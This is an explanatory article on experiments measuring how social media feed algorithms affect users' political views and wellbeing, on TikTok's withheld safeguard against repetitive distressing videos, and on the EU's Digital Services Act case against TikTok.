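The most important choices were about which accounts to follow on X. Among people who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. With about 280 people in each group, the difference is about ten people. On a broader measure, switching also increased follows of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

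### What people believed

The trials' results differ most on beliefs. Naijia Liu's team scored opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their first three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question (0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04). Most of the estimated effects of slanted recommendations were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

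The starting video mattered more. Moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one, which shows that the survey could detect persuasion. The difference was clear only when the recommendations were slanted. This suggests that a slanted recommender may prolong the influence of the video someone starts with.

The escalating series had no more effect than the constant one, although almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new. This is evidence against rapid escalation of opinion, at least on the minimum wage. For ethical reasons, the team avoided the topics that worry critics most, such as white nationalism and vaccines.

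The Facebook and Instagram trials also found almost no effects. The chronological feed didn't significantly change people's positions on issues or their affective polarisation, meaning hostility to the opposing party. Researchers commonly measure this hostility by asking people how warmly they feel toward each party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Eckles points to a tiny fall in the volunteers' knowledge of the news, of 0.035 standard deviations, but it isn't significant when researchers weight the answers to represent users in general. The trial with fewer like-minded sources found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

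On X, seeing fewer hostile posts for a week made people 2.11 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, and seeing more of them for a week made people 2.48 degrees colder. Each result alone is barely statistically significant. Together they are stronger evidence, because the two groups were different people and both shifted as the team had predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, a pair of results like this would occur by chance about once in 3,000 attempts.

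The shift of 2.11 degrees is about 0.1 standard deviations if people's answers typically vary by 20 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party, which makes it sound larger than it is. In surveys shown inside the feed, the group with fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants, 74%, said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

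The six-month trial also reduced affective polarisation, so the result on X is less likely to be specific to one week or one platform.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty, in line with the Meta trials. But the algorithm did change people's opinions about current events. The table compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one with people who stayed on the chronological feed.

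| Opinion | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

The switch moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Most of the movement came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed.

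Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much political content people saw. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The average was 32% among participants in the hostile-posts trial, whom the researchers had screened to make sure they saw some politics. Reordering a feed that is mostly family photos is less likely to affect anyone's politics. The researchers also asked different questions. People may keep their feelings about a party for decades but have no firm view of a new criminal investigation.

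Dropout can also distort a result. *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes a 28-day trial in 2024 in which people read X through an app that could hide posts by political leaders. According to the paper's title, hiding these posts made people less susceptible to misinformation. But about half of the participants dropped out, and if the altered feed influenced who left, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

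### Whether the effects outlast the feed

People who switched X's algorithm off did not move back to the left. Their score on the same index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this is because people who have used the ranked feed for years already follow the activists it promoted, and continue to see their posts in the chronological feed.

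A browser extension saved the algorithmic and chronological versions of some participants' feeds at the end of the seven weeks, which let the team test part of this explanation. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. The algorithm would therefore still have influenced what the first group saw if they had turned it off that day.

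That is good evidence of a lasting change in the feed, though it comes from a small group. The evidence for a lasting change in opinion is indirect, because nobody surveyed these people again after they returned to a chronological feed. The people who had chosen that feed before the experiment may also be easier to influence. The team found that differences in age, education and similar traits did not explain the result, but it could not check for differences in personality.

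If the explanation is right, many readers misunderstood what the 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram tested. The trials showed that taking the algorithm away from experienced users for three months doesn't undo its effects on their attitudes, if it had any. They couldn't show how it affected those users when they first joined. Experiments that take people off a platform entirely remove both the algorithm and the accounts they follow. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised on one measure. A 2020 deactivation trial found a fall in net support for Trump, but the fall did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

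### When only one user in a hundred responds

All these trials compare averages. If a feed shifts a fraction p of its users by d standard deviations and leaves everyone else unchanged, the average moves by p × d standard deviations.

The smallest average shift that a trial can reliably detect depends on its size. With n people in each of two equal groups, it is approximately

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × √(2 / n) standard deviations

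The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a trial of 5,000 people, n is 2,500 and the smallest detectable shift is 2.8 × 0.028 = 0.08 standard deviations. If only 1% of users respond, each must shift by 0.08 / 0.01 = 8 standard deviations for the trial to detect the effect. On a 100-degree thermometer where answers typically vary by 20 degrees, that would be a shift of 160 degrees.

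Asking people the same question before and after the trial makes the trial more sensitive, because researchers can adjust for existing differences between people. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, the smallest detectable shift falls by 40%. Even then, each susceptible person would have to move by about 95 degrees, from adoring the other party to loathing it, for the trial to detect the effect.

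Suppose instead that the feed shifts 1% of users by 20 degrees, which would be a serious change for each of them. Even with the earlier answers, a trial would need about 113,000 people to detect it. No trial in the table is close to that size. A finding of no average effect is therefore informative about most users, but it provides almost no evidence about a susceptible 1%.

Researchers can improve their chances of detecting an effect by counting the people whose answers pass a set threshold instead of averaging everyone's answers. Suppose 3% of the control group say they would support political violence, and the feed converts another 1% of users, raising the share in the other group to 4%. A trial of 5,000 people would have about a 50% chance of detecting this difference, and a trial of 10,000 would have nearly an 80% chance. The method works only if people admit to such views and the feed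 changes their answers enough to pass the threshold.

Researchers could also deliberately recruit susceptible people. If a fifth of the 5,000 participants were susceptible, each of them would need to shift by only 0.4 standard deviations for the experiment to detect an effect. But such people may be hard to recruit. Few of the most resentful respondents to the survey by Chen's team installed the browser extension. In one of the Meta trials, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

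### Years of use, and other people's feeds

Even the six-month trial is short compared with the years many people have spent on these platforms. Multiplying the effect of seven weeks does not give the effect of ten years, because opinions may keep moving, level off or return to where they started. The simulated recommenders that changed users' tastes needed many rounds to do it. Eckles suspects that repeated rounds also explain why the fall in Facebook use grew over the three months, since people who logged in less posted less, received fewer likes and then had less reason to log in. A platform can run much longer comparisons by withholding a change from some of its users, as TikTok did with an internal holdout group.

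Trials that change one person's feed at a time also miss effects that pass between people. Suppose a woman's ranked feed makes her 1 degree colder toward the other party, and her friends' ranked feeds make her another degree colder by making them more hostile. A trial that gives only her a chronological feed removes the first degree but not the second, so it measures half the total effect. Iyer notes that people with chronological feeds in the Meta trials still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked.

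To measure the whole effect, a platform would have to give entire groups of friends or entire towns the same feed and compare them with those given a different one. The effect on creators would be harder to measure. If they make angrier videos because a recommender rewards anger, those videos also reach the control group, and changing the feed in one town would hardly alter what they make.

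## Platforms' internal tests and the European case against TikTok

The trials of altered Facebook feeds had a little over 20,000 participants each. In 2022 TikTok ran a comparison in which about 15 million Americans went without a safeguard against runs of distressing videos. A platform doesn't have to recruit anyone for such a test, and it already has a record of every video it shows. Outsiders usually learn the results only if the company publishes them, a court or regulator obtains them, or someone leaks them.

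### How a holdout group works

A platform can test a change to its recommender by giving the new version to most users and withholding it from a small random group, called the holdout group. As in any randomised trial, later differences between the groups that are too large to be chance are due to the change.

Suppose a platform with 150 million users withholds a safeguard from 15 million of them. Among users who have the safeguard, 0.3% get a feed in which most of the videos are about sadness, compared with 0.5% in the holdout group. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.003 percentage points between groups this large, so the company can be confident that the safeguard works. About 75,000 people in the holdout group have such a feed, and the company can estimate that 30,000 of them would not have had it with the safeguard.

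Groups of this size can also reveal an effect on only 1% of users, which a trial of 5,000 people would probably miss unless each of them shifted by about 8 standard deviations. For the two groups in this example, the smallest detectable average shift is

2.8 × √(1/15,000,000 + 1/135,000,000) = 0.00076 standard deviations

so each of the 1% would have to shift by only about 0.08.

That applies only to things the company measures. Its logs show what people watched and when they came back, but it has to ask them whether they felt worse. A holdout also shares a weakness of the feed trials. If creators make fewer sad videos because 90% of users have the safeguard, the holdout group's feeds change too.

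### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful if watched repeatedly. It did not disclose that about 10% of its American users, including minors, would go without the new protection. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this on 4 August 2026, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) in which Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal demanded that TikTok explain.

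Bloomberg's reporting relied on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023, which the company handed over in a lawsuit and which remains under court seal. The Next Web describes it as a 14-page review that TikTok compiled after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. The test ran for up to a year, partly to find out whether the safer feed made people use the app less. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes TikTok as calling its decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily users and other core metrics.

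The review concerned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. TikTok randomly assigned his account to the holdout group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide in February. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break the platform's rules, and that almost 10% broke the rules.

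These figures don't show that the feed caused his death, or even that the safeguard would have changed the feed much. In the invented example, 45,000 of the 75,000 people with sad feeds would have had them anyway, and nobody could tell which ones. The recommender responds to what a person watches, and someone already in distress may watch more videos about sadness. A sad feed could therefore contribute to distress, reflect it, or both. Blackburn told Bloomberg that the boy had been happy and had no mental health issues before the videos, but neither the letter nor Carville's article describes any attempt by TikTok to establish what caused his death.

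The safeguard also can't account for the roughly 750 videos that broke TikTok's rules, because TikTok describes it as a tool for videos that follow the rules. Those videos point to a failure of moderation, which would have been a problem in either group.

Neither the senators' letter nor Carville's article gives a measured difference between the groups. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked TikTok to provide one, along with the full results, by 1 September. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much protection the holdout group missed. If the safeguard greatly reduced repetition, withholding it exposed many people to feeds they would otherwise have avoided, but if it did little, the people who had it were not well protected either.

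### Whether the test was justified

A company can't easily find out whether a safeguard works if it gives the safeguard to everyone at once. The senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but they object that TikTok seemed preoccupied with the effect on engagement, included minors in the test and told nobody about it. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods.

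In the 2023 review, TikTok's staff recommended withholding the update from less than 1% of users, for no more than seven days. They noted that even 1% would be at least 1.8 million Americans. With a group of that size, the company could still detect an average shift of about 0.002 standard deviations, so it does not appear to have needed 15 million people.

The time limit is harder to choose. Seven days is probably long enough to see whether a safeguard makes a feed less repetitive, but not to see how months of the same videos affect people. One compromise would be to give users in the holdout group the safeguard once distressing videos exceed a set share of their feed. Analysts would still count these users in the holdout group, which would keep the comparison fair but understate what happens to people who never get the safeguard.

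### What is known from Meta

Documents from American lawsuits also show that Meta has closely measured how its younger users behave. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature for taking a break. Even if the feature worked perfectly for the other 1%, it would hardly change the average for all teenagers. KGI adds that internal studies suggest Meta and TikTok have each classified millions of American minors as showing "objectively harmful usage" or "problematic use".

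These findings are mostly about when and how much teenagers use the apps. A boy who watches football clips until three in the morning could count as a problematic user without ever seeing a harmful video. The documents KGI describes are therefore good evidence that the companies can track risks to minors in detail, but weak evidence of what their recommenders led those minors to watch. KGI found that most of this data was missing from the risk assessments the companies produce under European law.

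### The Commission's two findings

That law is the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Under Article 34, a platform must assess the serious risks its service creates for society, including how its recommender's design contributes to them. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

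The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. On 6 November 2026 it announced its preliminary view that TikTok had failed in both duties. The Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more the feed recommends it. It considers this potentially harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

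Officials told journalists that investigators had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). One official said they had not really needed access to the exact algorithm. That is plausible, since a regulator can measure what a feed contains without knowing how the software chose it.

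The Commission also concluded that three of TikTok's safeguards fail. The main one is "dispersion", software meant to keep the feed from recommending too many similar videos in a row. Officials said that refreshing the feed, which is meant to give users a new start, helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release's explanation that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something.

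The Commission's claim about "not interested" concerns whether the feedback has a lasting effect. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, which couldn't test whether the effect fades by itself. The Commission has already asked platforms to make the effect last. As KGI points out, the EU's guidelines on protecting minors recommend that this kind of feedback have a "lasting impact" on the feed.

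If dispersion was as weak in 2022 as the Commission now says it is, the people in TikTok's holdout group lost little by going without it. But TikTok may have changed the software since then, so we can't tell from the Commission's view of the current version how well the earlier one worked.

### How TikTok rated the risk

TikTok had already identified part of the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company called the problem "Concentrated Content" and acknowledged that repeated viewing can affect people's well-being even when every video follows its rules.

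TikTok did not rate this risk separately but combined it with overuse, social comparison and dangerous challenges in a single category, which it rated "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. Readers therefore can't tell whether dispersion reduced repetition or whether some other measure lowered the rating.

TikTok partly based the lower rating on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so counting removals doesn't measure whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme. TikTok reported how many people had used the tools that users operate themselves, but didn't report what happened to their feeds afterwards. It also didn't state how much repetition dispersion allows.

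These criticisms are strong because TikTok could have measured the outcome directly. It could have run a holdout comparison, as it had three years earlier, to see how many similar videos people receive with and without dispersion.

### Repetition, not escalation

The Commission's case is about repeated exposure to similar videos, whereas most of the accusations against YouTube were about escalation. Officials said they deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, which one of them called the "least harmful" category. Their examples were "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. One such video may do no harm, but officials argue that hundreds or thousands can damage a person's mental well-being.

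Investigators therefore have to measure how many videos on a theme the same person receives, over what period, and how close together. A classifier that labels each video as harmful or harmless would not flag a feed made up entirely of mild videos about dieting. The table describes three invented feeds of 100 videos each.

| Feed | Dieting videos | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 20 | 20 |
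| Spread out | 20 | 1 |
| Spread out and reduced | 5 | 1 |

Software that only breaks up clusters could turn the first feed into the second. Measured by the longest run of dieting videos, which falls from 20 to 1, that is a complete success, but the user still sees just as many of them. The Commission complains that TikTok's measures don't do enough to reduce how often the feed recommends similar content, so it might still object to the second feed.

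Total viewing also matters, because the same share of a feed can mean different amounts of exposure. If 20% of the videos in a feed are about dieting, someone who watches 50 videos a day sees 10 about dieting, while someone who watches 500 sees 100.

Investigators can more easily prove that a platform repeatedly recommends similar videos than that it recommends increasingly extreme ones, because they don't have to agree on how to rank videos by extremity. They must still decide which videos are similar, and software that groups videos about recovering from an eating disorder with videos that encourage one could take useful material away from someone who wants it.

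Showing that repetition harms people is also harder than showing that it happens. Randomised trials of altered feeds have mostly measured effects on political opinions, not what weeks of videos about sadness do to a teenager. The Commission's public statements don't give a measured effect on users either. The lack of a measured effect matters less in law than in science, because Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce risks, and a platform can neglect a serious risk before anyone has measured the damage. But if TikTok contests the risk, the Commission will need convincing evidence that it is real.

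### TikTok's reply and what happens next

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how its platform works. It also said it gives people "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok's public statement includes no figures to answer the criticism of dispersion or the "not interested" button.

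The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission must also consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a decision and fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In the meantime, it has suggested that TikTok rely more on preferences users state explicitly, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would help someone who can't look away from videos that upset them. It wouldn't help someone who also taps "like" on those videos, because a like would still count as a sign of interest. Without viewing time, TikTok would also have much less information about what most users want to avoid, since few people send negative feedback.

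*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts this as the fifth set of preliminary findings against TikTok and complains that there have been no far-reaching consequences so far. The earlier sets included one in February 2026 on addictive design, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and one in July on the protection of minors. TikTok settled a separate part of the case, on advertising, by making binding commitments in December 2025.

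Other platforms may face similar charges. The European Commission (2026) confirmed that it has also opened proceedings against the providers of Instagram and Facebook over how algorithms and addictive design affect minors. Officials told journalists that they were looking beyond TikTok but would not discuss other companies.

### Secret tests and access to data

The Commission spent two and a half years building its testing system and won't reveal exactly how it works, because platforms could then adapt to the tests. The concern is reasonable, since TikTok already detects automated accounts, and its stricter checks ended the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues in November 2024. A company that could recognise the regulator's accounts could show them a more varied feed than other users get.

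Secrecy also makes the result hard to evaluate. One account watching 540 videos a day would reach 20,000 in about 37 days, while a hundred accounts could reach the same total with 200 videos each. Using a hundred accounts would reveal more about how feeds vary but less about any single feed. Readers can't tell from the public figure how many accounts investigators used, whether they compared those accounts with controls, or how often they agreed on a label.

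TikTok can examine the file, which provides some scrutiny, but it has an interest in the outcome. The Commission could publish its definitions, error rates and results for each theme while keeping the details of its test accounts secret. Outside researchers could then judge the evidence without platforms learning how to spot a test.

Researchers could also investigate for themselves if they had the data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let eligible researchers study publicly accessible data, such as videos and like counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. For TikTok, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which supported the Commission's investigation.

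Public data can show how many dieting videos exist and how popular they are, but not that one girl received 300 of them in a week. To see that, researchers need TikTok's internal records of what it showed each user. The results of holdout tests would be even more useful, because TikTok has already assigned users at random. Researchers might not be able to get the results of the 2022 test under the law, since the test involved American users and the law covers risks in the EU.

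Even researchers' access to TikTok's public data, the simpler kind of access, has caused conflict. IT-Online notes that the Commission issued preliminary findings on it in October 2025, as part of the same proceedings.

### The proposed KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy Act (EU KIDS Act), which would regulate children's feeds more directly. It is separate from the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, an American bill with the same initials that the House of Representatives passed in June.

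The European proposal would stop platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. The law would also set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Children aged 13 and 14 could use only "mini accounts" that their parents set up, for up to an hour a day. Breaches could bring fines of up to 6% (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*).

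The effect of the rule on recommendations would depend on the word "solely". If a platform based 95% of a video's score on predicted viewing time and 5% on what children said they wanted to see, it would no longer be relying solely on engagement, but its feed might look almost the same. In October 2025 members of the European Parliament had asked for stricter limits. Their demands, listed in the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, included a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and an end to recommendations based on profiling them.

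The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law. The proposed age limits would let 15- to 17-year-olds open ordinary accounts, so only the rules on recommenders could protect them from repetitive feeds.
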